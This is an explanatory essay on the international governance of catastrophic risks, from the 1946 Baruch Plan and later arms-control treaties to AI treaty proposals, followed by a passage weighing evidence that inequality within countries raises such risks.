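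The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. It would own and run the world's uranium mines and refineries, operate its own reactors, and have a monopoly on any activity with a military use. Countries could still run power stations, with fuel from the authority and under its inspection. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

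The design contained a technical mistake. The experts believed the authority could "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is impossible. Countries with licensed power stations would therefore have been closer to a bomb than the experts thought.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch made four important changes to the design:

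- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto on atomic matters.
- Private companies would do the mining and refining. The authority would own or manage only the activities that could threaten world security, and would license or inspect the rest.
- A survey of Soviet resources would come first, at a stage when the United States would give up little in return.

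When Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries renounce atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have disarmed first, with little assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

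In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Both superpowers had continued their bomb programmes during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the plan failed

Some critics blame Baruch. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan, and he chose as advisers friends who knew little about atomic matters. He also made the veto his main issue, although Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and they could do so whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told Americans that abolishing the veto was essential,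 which left him little room to compromise.

Another explanation is that neither government was negotiating in good faith. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control, whereas the historian Shane Maddock sees it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the experts who wrote the original design sincerely believed in it. By the middle of 1946, however, the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its bomb programme. American officials also had a military reason to keep the bomb, because their shrinking army could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion.

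Even sincere negotiators would have had trouble agreeing on the order of the stages. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to disclose both its supplies and its progress at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Gromyko's proposed order favored the Soviet Union just as heavily.

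Inspection raised a similar problem. The United States needed inspections thorough enough to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, while the Soviet Union could not tolerate inspectors learning enough to threaten its security. An agreement had to meet both conditions, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have done so in 1946.

Technology can change how much access countries need to verify an arms agreement. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites, without sending anyone onto the other's territory. That year they signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons, without an international authority.

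Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure in 1946 was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Better-informed officials would probably have failed too. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Still, the case counts heavily against the idea that fear alone will lead rivals to accept a world authority. The superpowers had recently been allies, and the world had just seen a catastrophic war and the destruction of two cities. Since they failed to agree even then, a danger that nobody has yet witnessed is unlikely to lead rivals to agree.

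But the episode also provides some evidence that proposals that seem naive in normal times can become government policy in a crisis, even if they don't become treaties. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had made international ownership its official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a spectacular new technology and a widespread sense that ordinary politics had failed.

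### Treaties with and without inspectors

*You need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 effectively ended the chance of a central atomic authority. The post notes that a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, but it owns no mines and cannot punish anyone. Since 1970 its main task has been to check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for promised civilian technology. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors.

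| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Nearly every state. Israel and Egypt are among the few outside |
| Who may keep the weapons | The five states that tested one before 1967 | Nobody |
| Inspection | The IAEA checks nuclear material in states without weapons, with wider access where a state has agreed to it | None |
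| Enforcement | The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions | A member can complain to the Security Council |
| Major violations | Secret work in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | A large Soviet weapons programme |

Nuclear inspectors have a mixed record. Before the 1991 Gulf War they visited the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb in buildings it hadn't declared. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, and most countries have accepted it. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where by 1992 their measurements showed that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

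North Korea continued its nuclear weapons programme after it was caught. It announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons through many rounds of UN sanctions. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored those sanctions. Iran's case also shows how much enforcement depends on powerful states. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Iran accepted limits in a 2015 deal with six powers, but the United States left the deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without the Council's authorisation.

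The Biological Weapons Convention failed more badly. The Soviet Union helped write it, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

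Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheats and expose drug companies' secrets. The 1946 talks on controlling atomic energy had faced the same conflict between reassuring other countries and intruding on them. The conflict is worse in biology because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use much of the same equipment.

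*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey of arrangements as they stood in 2019, reports that the chemical weapons inspectorate had around 500 staff and about €70 million a year, while the convention banning biological weapons had a support unit of three. More money would help, but it wouldn't allow the unit to enter a laboratory if the government refused.

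### Whether the treaties deserve the credit

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but even today only nine do. Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty see this low number as its main achievement, but many countries had other reasons to do without the bomb. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to stop work that could have led to weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Countries like these may have joined the treaty because they had already decided to do without weapons.

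The treaty could still have helped such decisions last. A government that gives up weapons wants evidence that its neighbours have done the same, and inspectors can supply it. Inspectors also force a country that cheats to hide its work, which slows it down and gives other states time to respond. Alliances and inspections probably reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

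The treaty is a much weaker explanation for why the countries that do have nuclear weapons have not used them since 1945, because it lets five of them keep their arsenals and does not bind the others. Deterrence and luck are the main candidate explanations, and the earlier dispute over near misses is relevant to how much each contributed. Agreements between Washington and Moscow helped cut the number of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. Rhodes and Kemp nevertheless judge that an all-out war could still cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

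Those cuts may have been easier because, as Zaidi and Dafoe mention, extra warheads add little to a country's security once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, so it can give some up with little loss. They see no similar point for AI, where each improvement could bring a further military or economic advantage. If they are right, the nuclear cuts are a poor guide to what states would accept for AI.

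Biological weapons provide a partial check on these explanations. Few countries have had a biological deterrent since 1975, and governments have hardly ever used such weapons in war. The ban may have helped by making them shameful. But germs are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the attacker's own soldiers, so most armies had little use for them. The Soviet government did want them, and the ban, which had no inspectors, did not restrain its weapons programme.

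This record supports the claim that international inspection helps reduce risk. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea, whereas nobody could make the Soviet Union open its biological laboratories. The evidence that international enforcement helps is weaker, because enforcement has worked mainly when powerful states wanted it to.

### What international bodies cover and what they leave out

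Rhodes and Kemp's survey lists the treaties, organisations and expert networks that dealt with each of the main catastrophic dangers and with some of the conditions that could make them worse.

| Danger or condition | What existed in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, IAEA inspections | Arsenals still very large, little preparation for the aftermath |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Broad coverage by health bodies and treaties | No inspection of weapons work, weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
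| Climate change | A UN convention and the Paris Agreement | Weak compliance, no plan for sudden tipping points |
| Asteroids | Good detection and warning | Preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanoes | Networks of scientists | No organisation responsible for the risk |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | Non-binding decisions | Almost no binding rules |
| Human-level AI | Voluntary work by companies and researchers | No direct international law |
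| Inequality | A non-binding UN goal, exchange of tax information | No direct international governance |

They found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to all these dangers. Attention also bore little relation to the size of the risk. By their figures, super-volcanic eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years, more than ten times as often as globally catastrophic asteroid impacts, yet governments had organised less against eruptions. This is partly because a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid, while nobody knows how to stop an eruption.

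The survey measured whether arrangements existed, not whether they reduced the danger. Climate change had some of the most extensive arrangements, but emissions were still on course for warming of 2.0 to 4.9°C by 2100. The number of environmental treaties is an even poorer guide to whether they work. A database that Rhodes and Kemp cite contains 1,300 multilateral and over 2,200 bilateral agreements, yet a standard index of wildlife populations had more than halved since 1970.

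A few agreements appear to have worked. The fuller text of the survey in *An Anthology of Global Risk* credits the success of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer largely to its enforcement and its limits on trade with non-members. Rhodes and Kemp also think that a 1976 ban on using weather modification as a weapon helped reduce research, since American work on it had fallen sharply by 1979. The evidence for the ban's effect is weaker, because governments may already have been losing interest.

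Their own recommendations are more modest than a world authority. They suggest better forecasting at the United Nations, possibly a body to coordinate work on different risks, and "tail risk treaties", which would require rapid action when warning signs of a catastrophe appeared. Since their survey, countries have adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Organization and begun to build institutions for AI.

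### AI as the current test

The new AI institutions mostly produce information and discussion. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records that the UN General Assembly has established an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can order a government or company to do anything. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could bind only the countries that joined, and only as far as they agreed.

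The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the treaty requires AI to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not specifically address extinction risk. They reach the same conclusion about the European Union's AI Act.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. The briefing created no obligations, but the Council can make rules that bind every UN member. In 2004, for example, its Resolution 1540 required all states to keep non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. The United States and China, the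 two leading countries in AI, both have a veto.

Those two countries announced a dialogue on AI later that month, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November, so in early October it had not yet happened. The channel could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what they may build.

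Several researchers have proposed AI safety treaties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review these proposals and add their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would apply to any AI system whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the system and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

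Computation is attractive as a trigger because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and inspectors can count them. This partly answers the worry that AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count. But researchers disagree about where to set the threshold, and the proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold would also go out of date as developers learned to achieve the same abilities with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that once took 10²⁵ operations to build would take about 6 × 10²³ after four years.

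A harder problem is deciding when a risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI systems are immature, and the British safety institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. One researcher they cite, Righetti, therefore wants tests that could convince politicians of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a bioweapon. Two others, Miotti and Wasil, would make developers prove that their systems are safe. When the evidence is unclear, development would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

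Some proposals go further and resemble the Acheson–Lilienthal design. Miotti and Wasil would allow only a multinational consortium to build systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Any national project above that limit would be a violation, whatever its purpose, as with uranium under the 1946 plan. However, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and already sell it around the world. An international owner would therefore have to take over an existing industry.

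The conditional treaty could legally compel a company to stop, but the institutes would have no police, so enforcing a pause would depend on the government of the country where the company was based. A government that saw the company as vital to its security might refuse, much as North Korea left the nuclear treaty when it no longer wanted inspections.

Druzin and colleagues argue that existing international law already requires states to act. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Lawyers still dispute what that principle requires. Even if an international court accepted the argument, it might be unable to enforce its ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security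 Council resolution calling on it to comply.

### Why the United Nations is hard to change

Many of these weaknesses stem from the veto, which the UN Charter protects from reform. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly, or 129 of its 193 members. Two-thirds of all members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. One permanent member can therefore block an amendment that the other 192 countries support. Abolishing the veto would require all five to give up that power.

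UN members have amended the Charter only a few times, mainly to enlarge the organization's councils. In the most important case, some permanent members of the Security Council changed their minds. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to expand the Council from eleven seats to fifteen, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All four had ratified the change by 1965, after newly independent countries had pressed for more seats. But the new seats carried no veto, so the permanent members gave up relatively little.

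In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, Day (2024) writes that world government is completely "off the table" among serious politicians. He groups current proposals for managing catastrophic risk into central bodies with narrower tasks, scientific panels, and offices that represent future generations. One proposal would have future generations represented by the UN's Trusteeship Council, which once supervised colonies on their way to independence and now has no territories left. This would probably require amending the UN Charter. The General Assembly was able to create a scientific panel for AI partly because a panel doesn't require an amendment. Day doubts that panels would be enough, because scientists may need decades to reach a consensus and governments can then ignore it.

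Reformers can also bypass the Charter. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, which may embarrass that member but doesn't overturn the veto. A group of countries could instead write a separate treaty with its own voting rules and no veto. It would bind only the countries that joined, so if the United States or China stayed out, it would not cover some of the most advanced AI developers.

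## How inequality within countries could raise the risk

A country does not need a treaty or a Security Council vote to reduce inequality among its own residents. If doing so made a global catastrophe less likely, it would be one of the few reforms in this debate that a government could carry out alone.

Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argue that inequality within countries would probably raise existential risk. They think it could do so by letting a rich minority capture public institutions, lowering trust, polarising politics, and slowing the growth of the wisdom that a society needs to handle new technology. They also note that in rich countries, higher inequality has gone with higher carbon emissions in recent decades, and that climate change could worsen other dangers by causing conflicts over water.

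Schmidt and Juijn's claim concerns only inequality in disposable income (income after taxes and transfers) within rich countries, roughly the members of the OECD. That group includes four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and Israel) but not Russia or China. They ask only whether a small cut from today's level of inequality would help. They don't choose a policy for achieving it, which they call a serious limitation, and they don't ask whether governments could reduce the risk more by spending the same money on something else. Even if every step of their argument were right, it would support the contribution claim but not prove the necessity claim.

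Nobody can run experiments on extinction, so it is reasonable to let each piece of weak evidence shift beliefs a little, as long as opposing evidence also counts and no piece is counted several times because several of the proposed links between inequality and the risk depend on it.

### Elite capture

Schmidt and Juijn compare good institutions to a strong immune system, which helps against any infection. A competent health ministry or an honest regulator would help against most dangers, including unforeseen ones. Elite capture occurs when a wealthy or powerful minority controls such institutions for its own benefit. Schmidt and Juijn expect captured institutions to invest less in public goods and plan less for the long term, partly because oil, gas and weapons companies are well organised and answer to shareholders who want quick profits.

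Suppose a safety rule would cost one company $1 billion and benefit each of 300 million citizens by $10. The country would gain $2 billion overall, but the company has a strong reason to lobby against the rule and no citizen has much reason to lobby for it. This can also happen in a country with low income inequality, such as Norway, which has a powerful oil industry. Inequality makes the problem worse if it gives a few people much more money to spend on politics, and in that case limits on lobbying and campaign spending might help more directly than redistribution.

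Schmidt and Juijn cite several studies, including one by Chong and Gradstein (2007), as evidence that inequality makes institutions worse. But bad institutions also create inequality, for instance when corrupt officials give contracts to their friends. Schmidt and Juijn accept that causation runs both ways, which could strengthen their case. For example, if each extra unit of inequality worsened institutions by 0.5 units, and each unit of worse institutions added 0.4 units of inequality, an initial rise of 1 unit in inequality would eventually grow to 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.25 units, and institutions would end up 0.625 units worse instead of 0.5.

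Even if inequality has no effect on institutions, the two will still be correlated, because bad institutions produce inequality. In that case, taxing the rich would not change the institutions. A simple comparison of countries cannot distinguish this case from one in which inequality does affect institutions.

### Rich donors and patient elites

One objection to reducing inequality is that rich people pay for much of the work on catastrophic risk. Schmidt and Juijn mention the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker whose money came mainly from a co-founder of Facebook. They reply that reducing income inequality would be unlikely to eliminate the large fortunes that this work depends on.

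That reply weakens their own argument, because the fortunes that survive could also keep paying for lobbyists. They might answer that a few donors can fund a research field, while capturing a government takes many rich people or a whole industry. Their reply is also no defense of the wealth taxes that other reformers want. A 3% annual tax on a fortune of $10 billion would take $300 million a year, some of which the owner might have given to pandemic research. The government could spend the money on the same research, but it would be tempted to let other countries pay for it instead.

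Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, want existential risk researchers to diversify their field and make its policy recommendations more democratic. Dependence on donors will make this difficult if a few of them decide which projects survive. Nobody has measured whether these donors help safety more than other rich people harm it by lobbying.

Another objection is that rich people may be more patient than poorer voters, and so more willing to make sacrifices now to prevent a distant disaster. Someone who discounts future wellbeing by 5% a year gives a benefit fifty years away about a twelfth of the weight of the same benefit today, while someone who discounts it by 0.2% a year gives it about nine-tenths. If poorer voters used the higher rate and rich people the lower one, rich people would value preventing a catastrophe in fifty years more than ten times as highly as poorer voters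 would.

Schmidt and Juijn doubt that this patience would influence policy. Lobbyists usually work on whatever bill is before parliament, and a patient strategy would need many rich people to coordinate for decades. They also think relying on a far-sighted elite is risky, because if its members turned out to be selfish after they had weakened the courts and elections, the public would have trouble removing them.

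### Trust and information

*Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, the preprint that calls redistribution necessary, treats loss of trust as central. It argues that inequality destroys trust and information sharing, which makes collective action harder in every form of society, democratic or not. In announcing the preprint, Jehn (2026) explained that inequality also raises the risk of catastrophe by weakening democracies.

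The trust pathway is easiest to see in a pandemic. If each infected person would infect four others, an outbreak shrinks only when more than 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of the population is immune. A vaccine that works perfectly can stop the outbreak if 80% of people accept it, but not if distrust lowers that share to 70%. People who distrust officials may also hide their symptoms, so the government learns about an outbreak later.

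Many safeguards need much less public trust than a vaccination campaign does. A rule that companies must screen orders for dangerous DNA depends on those companies and their inspectors, and the locks on a nuclear weapon depend on the armed forces. Public distrust could still make it harder to pass a screening rule or fund its inspectors, but that effect is less direct.

Schmidt and Juijn cite research, including work by Knack and Keefer, that links inequality to lower trust and lower trust to weaker public goods. They also quote a 2011 study by Oishi and colleagues, which found that people on lower incomes were less happy when inequality was greater. Perceived unfairness and lack of trust explained this link, while lower household income did not. The result fits the preprint's account, but it is a correlation. Corruption, for example, could both enrich a few people and make everyone else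 distrustful.

### What disaster deaths show

Natural disasters are one test of whether more equal societies protect their people better. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied annual deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had no fewer disasters than poorer ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. According to Schmidt and Juijn, Kahn's data also give some evidence that more equal countries had significantly lower death rates, after allowing for national income.

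Floods show a similar pattern. Across 573 major floods in 67 middle- and high-income countries between 1990 and 2018, a Gini coefficient 3 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, was associated with about 16% more deaths. This estimate adjusts for average income and the number of people exposed, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 33%, so the true association could be very small.

Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2005), in *Earthquake fatalities*, relate earthquake deaths to average income and inequality, which together affect how likely people are to take collective action. Inequality could discourage collective action if rich families buy well-built houses and then see little reason to pay for the inspectors who would make everyone else's houses safe. The same reasoning might apply to a pandemic, since rich families can isolate more comfortably than poor ones. It applies less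 well to a nuclear winter, because money would buy much less protection.

All of these findings are correlations. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) lists lower inequality with higher income, less corruption and more democracy among the features that earlier research had linked to disaster deaths. Since these features tend to occur together, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Disasters can also increase inequality, because poor families may lose everything they own while richer ones have insurance.

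The evidence about institutions is better than the evidence about inequality. In *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,000 floods between 2000 and 2018. They trained a model on some of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. Countries with accountable institutions and little armed conflict had fewer flood deaths, even after allowing for their level of development. The model predicts that average flood mortality would fall by nearly half if every country had New Zealand's level of democracy, institutional quality and peace. Vesco and colleagues warn against taking this exercise literally, and a model can predict deaths well without showing what causes them.

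One example from Vesco and colleagues counts against the view that redistribution has to come first. Bangladesh greatly reduced its flood deaths by investing in early warnings, local preparation and evacuation. When Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, millions of people left in time. Vesco and colleagues credit capable and accountable institutions, which Bangladesh built while it was still fairly poor.

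These studies are also limited because they count deaths after a disaster has begun. A cyclone arrives whatever the government does, whereas people cause a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Evidence about floods may therefore help in judging how well a society would cope with a catastrophe, but it is almost no help in judging how likely the catastrophe is.

### Polarisation and conflict

Inequality might make a catastrophe more likely to start if it leads to conflict. Schmidt and Juijn argue that inequality polarises politics and that polarisation raises the risk of violence within and between countries. Conflict makes governments more likely to use dangerous weapons on purpose, and it also makes accidents more likely, as the false alarms of the Cold War showed.

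Their main evidence for the first step comes from Bonica and colleagues (2013), who compared income inequality in the United States with polarisation in the House of Representatives. The correlation was as high as 0.95, depending on the period, where 1 would mean that the two always moved exactly in step. But two things that both rise for decades will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. If 95% of the variation in each comes from a shared upward trend and the rest is unrelated noise, their correlation will be 0.95.

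Correlations with inequality can also suggest that it lowers the risk. Inequality in the United States has risen since the 1970s, while the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s. The end of the Cold War explains that fall much better than inequality does, and other events may also explain why inequality and polarisation rose together. Schmidt and Juijn acknowledge that a third factor or reverse causation probably accounts for at least part of that correlation.

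Schmidt and Juijn expect populist leaders to cooperate less on global public goods and to take more risks in foreign policy. They also cite a preliminary analysis by Darvas and Efstathiou (2016), which found that more unequal American states were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, after controlling for income, race and education, but an analysis of states cannot show whether inequality changed anyone's vote.

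Polarisation could also make arms control harder without causing violence. The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, and one party almost never has that many seats. In 2010 the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty would have failed without the votes of 13 Republicans. But agreement between parties can be dangerous too. The United States built its largest nuclear arsenal in the 1960s, when inequality was lower and the two parties in Congress were closer together than they are now.

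### Democratic erosion

The best evidence on the preprint's other pathway comes from *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024), which covers 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. Rau and Stokes define erosion as an elected leader weakening the checks on his or her own power, for example by harassing journalists or packing the courts. They counted a country as eroding if expert ratings showed a decline both in checks from voters and civil society and in checks from courts and the legislature.

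Their simplest model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = −4.934 + 0.067G

where p is the probability that a democracy is eroding in a given year and G is its Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers, from 0 to 100. Each extra point of inequality raises the odds of erosion by about 7%, and ten extra points nearly double them. For Sweden, with a Gini of 26.4 in 2017, the predicted probability is 4%. For the United States, at 38.4, it is 8.4%, and for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, it is 31%.

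These are the chances that a country is in a period of erosion, not that one starts in a given year. Periods of erosion lasted nine years on average, so the chance of one starting in any one year is much lower. The data also include only 23 such periods, so they contain less information than 1,922 separate yearly observations would. After Rau and Stokes allow for the similarity between observations from the same country, a ten-point rise in inequality is associated with odds of erosion about 1.4 to 2.7 times as high (95% confidence interval).

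They found the same association with four different sources of Gini data, with wealth in place of income, and after allowing for polarisation, national income and the age of the democracy. It also held when they compared each country with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on features that never change, such as geography or colonial history. Changes that affect both inequality and politics could still produce the association. If imports closed a region's factories, for example, wages might fall and angry voters might turn to a strongman, and a transfer of money might not win them back.

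Reverse causation, in which democratic erosion increases inequality, is less of a worry, though Rau and Stokes cannot rule it out. Incomes became more equal as democracy eroded under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador. But in *Professor Stokes*, an interview with the populism research centre ECPS, Stokes says there is no systematic evidence yet about how such leaders affect inequality.

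Other researchers are more cautious about the link. Schechtl (2025) calls the research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and measures income instead of wealth. Douwenga, van Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is enough?*, find reasonably robust evidence that people support democracy less when inequality in their own country is higher. They also find lower support in more unequal countries, but differences in national income could explain it.

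Inequality was also far from the only influence. In a model that adds national income and the calendar year, Rau and Stokes found that the odds of democratic erosion rose by about 20% each year. In that model, less than five years raised the odds as much as the whole gap in inequality between Sweden and the United States. Rau and Stokes suggest that leaders learned from one another how to weaken democracy. If so, a government that cut inequality would still face most of the danger.

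A rough calculation suggests that a realistic reform might reduce the risk only slightly. If the association is entirely causal, cutting the United States' Gini coefficient by 3 points would lower its predicted probability of erosion from 8.4% to about 7.0%. Assume also, with no evidence either way, that erosion doubles a country's contribution to the risk of a global catastrophe. The United States' expected contribution would then fall from 1.084 to 1.070 times the normal level, or by about 1.3%. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might still think this worthwhile, but many other measures could easily do more.

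### Whether democracies are safer

To link weaker democracy to a greater risk of catastrophe, the preprint argues that democracies seem to invest the most resources and foresight in preventing global catastrophes. *Democratic resilience*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that citizens' assemblies in the European Union have recommended stricter climate policies than their governments have adopted. Unlike most voters, members of these assemblies have time to study a problem. The essay notes that no such assembly had yet considered global catastrophic risk.

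The essay also points out that established democracies rarely or never fight each other. If that continued, a world with more democracies would have fewer pairs of countries that might go to war. A free press can help too, by making dangerous projects harder to hide. Soviet officials could blame contaminated meat for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk because no newspaper was free to investigate.

Democracies have also created some of the dangers. The United States secretly built the first atomic bombs and dropped two. American companies now lead in AI, and the companies and voters who benefit may resist limits on it. Democratic erosion could matter more in a country that has dangerous technology, but Rau and Stokes did not study what eroding democracies do with weapons or laboratories.

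### Collective wisdom

The most speculative channel concerns what Schmidt and Juijn call differential progress. A technology is more dangerous if it arrives before people have learned to control it, so the speed of invention matters less than how far safeguards lag behind. For example, before equipment that can print the 1918 influenza virus becomes common, governments need to be able to stop terrorists from using it to do so.

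Schmidt and Juijn suggest that equal societies encourage solidarity, and that people who care about strangers in their own country may also come to care about foreigners and future generations, which would make them more willing to pay for safeguards. They cite Wilkinson and Pickett (2010), who found that more equal societies give more development aid and score better on an index of peacefulness. They also speculate that better safety nets would let more people study the humanities and social sciences, which might help a society understand the dangers it faces.

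But the correlation with aid may exist because people who already value solidarity vote for both aid and redistribution. Schmidt and Juijn concede that this channel depends on both low inequality and the values needed to maintain it. A government that raised taxes against the wishes of most voters might reduce income inequality without changing those values. Values also change slowly, perhaps too slowly to reduce the risk from a technology that is already close.

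The Australian Treasury lecture instead attributes the gap between capability and safety to competition and free-riding. Both would remain if every citizen had the same income, although people in an equal society might be more willing to pay for safeguards. Schmidt and Juijn also consider whether equality would speed up economic growth and whether growth would make the world safer, but reach no firm view on the second question.

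### From separate links to a whole argument

None of the studies behind these channels measures the risk of a catastrophe from technology, so each channel depends on at least three assumptions: that inequality weakens some part of society, that this weakness leads to poorer safeguards against dangerous technology, and that poorer safeguards make a catastrophe more likely. If each assumption independently has a 0.6 probability of being true, the probability that all three are true is 0.6³, or about 0.22, so a channel can be unlikely to hold even when each assumption is plausible.

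Inequality could raise the risk through any one of four channels, which softens this conclusion. If capture, distrust, polarisation and slower growth of wisdom are independent, and each has a 21.6% chance of holding, the probability that at least one holds is 1 − (1 − 0.216)⁴, or about 62%.

The channels are not fully separate, however, since they all end with poorer safeguards making a catastrophe more likely. If they share that last link, the chance that inequality adds any risk falls to about 50%. It falls to about 35% if they also share the middle link, for example because capture and distrust both cause harm through the same weak institutions. These figures would be the same whether inequality added a thousandth to the risk or a third.

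## Inequality in the history of societal collapse

Statistics on modern democracies and disasters cover only a few decades, whereas *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) examines about five thousand years of states and empires. Kemp argues that inequality repeatedly made them fragile and now endangers the whole world. He also thinks finding a separate technical fix for each threat is useful but short-sighted. For example, the nuclear cuts that began in the 1980s removed most warheads but did not prevent new arms races over algorithms and drones.

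### How hierarchies form and fail

Kemp uses the word "Goliath" for a society in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He prefers it to "civilisation" because early states practised slavery, conquest and sometimes human sacrifice. Their rulers held power over decisions, resources, violence and information.

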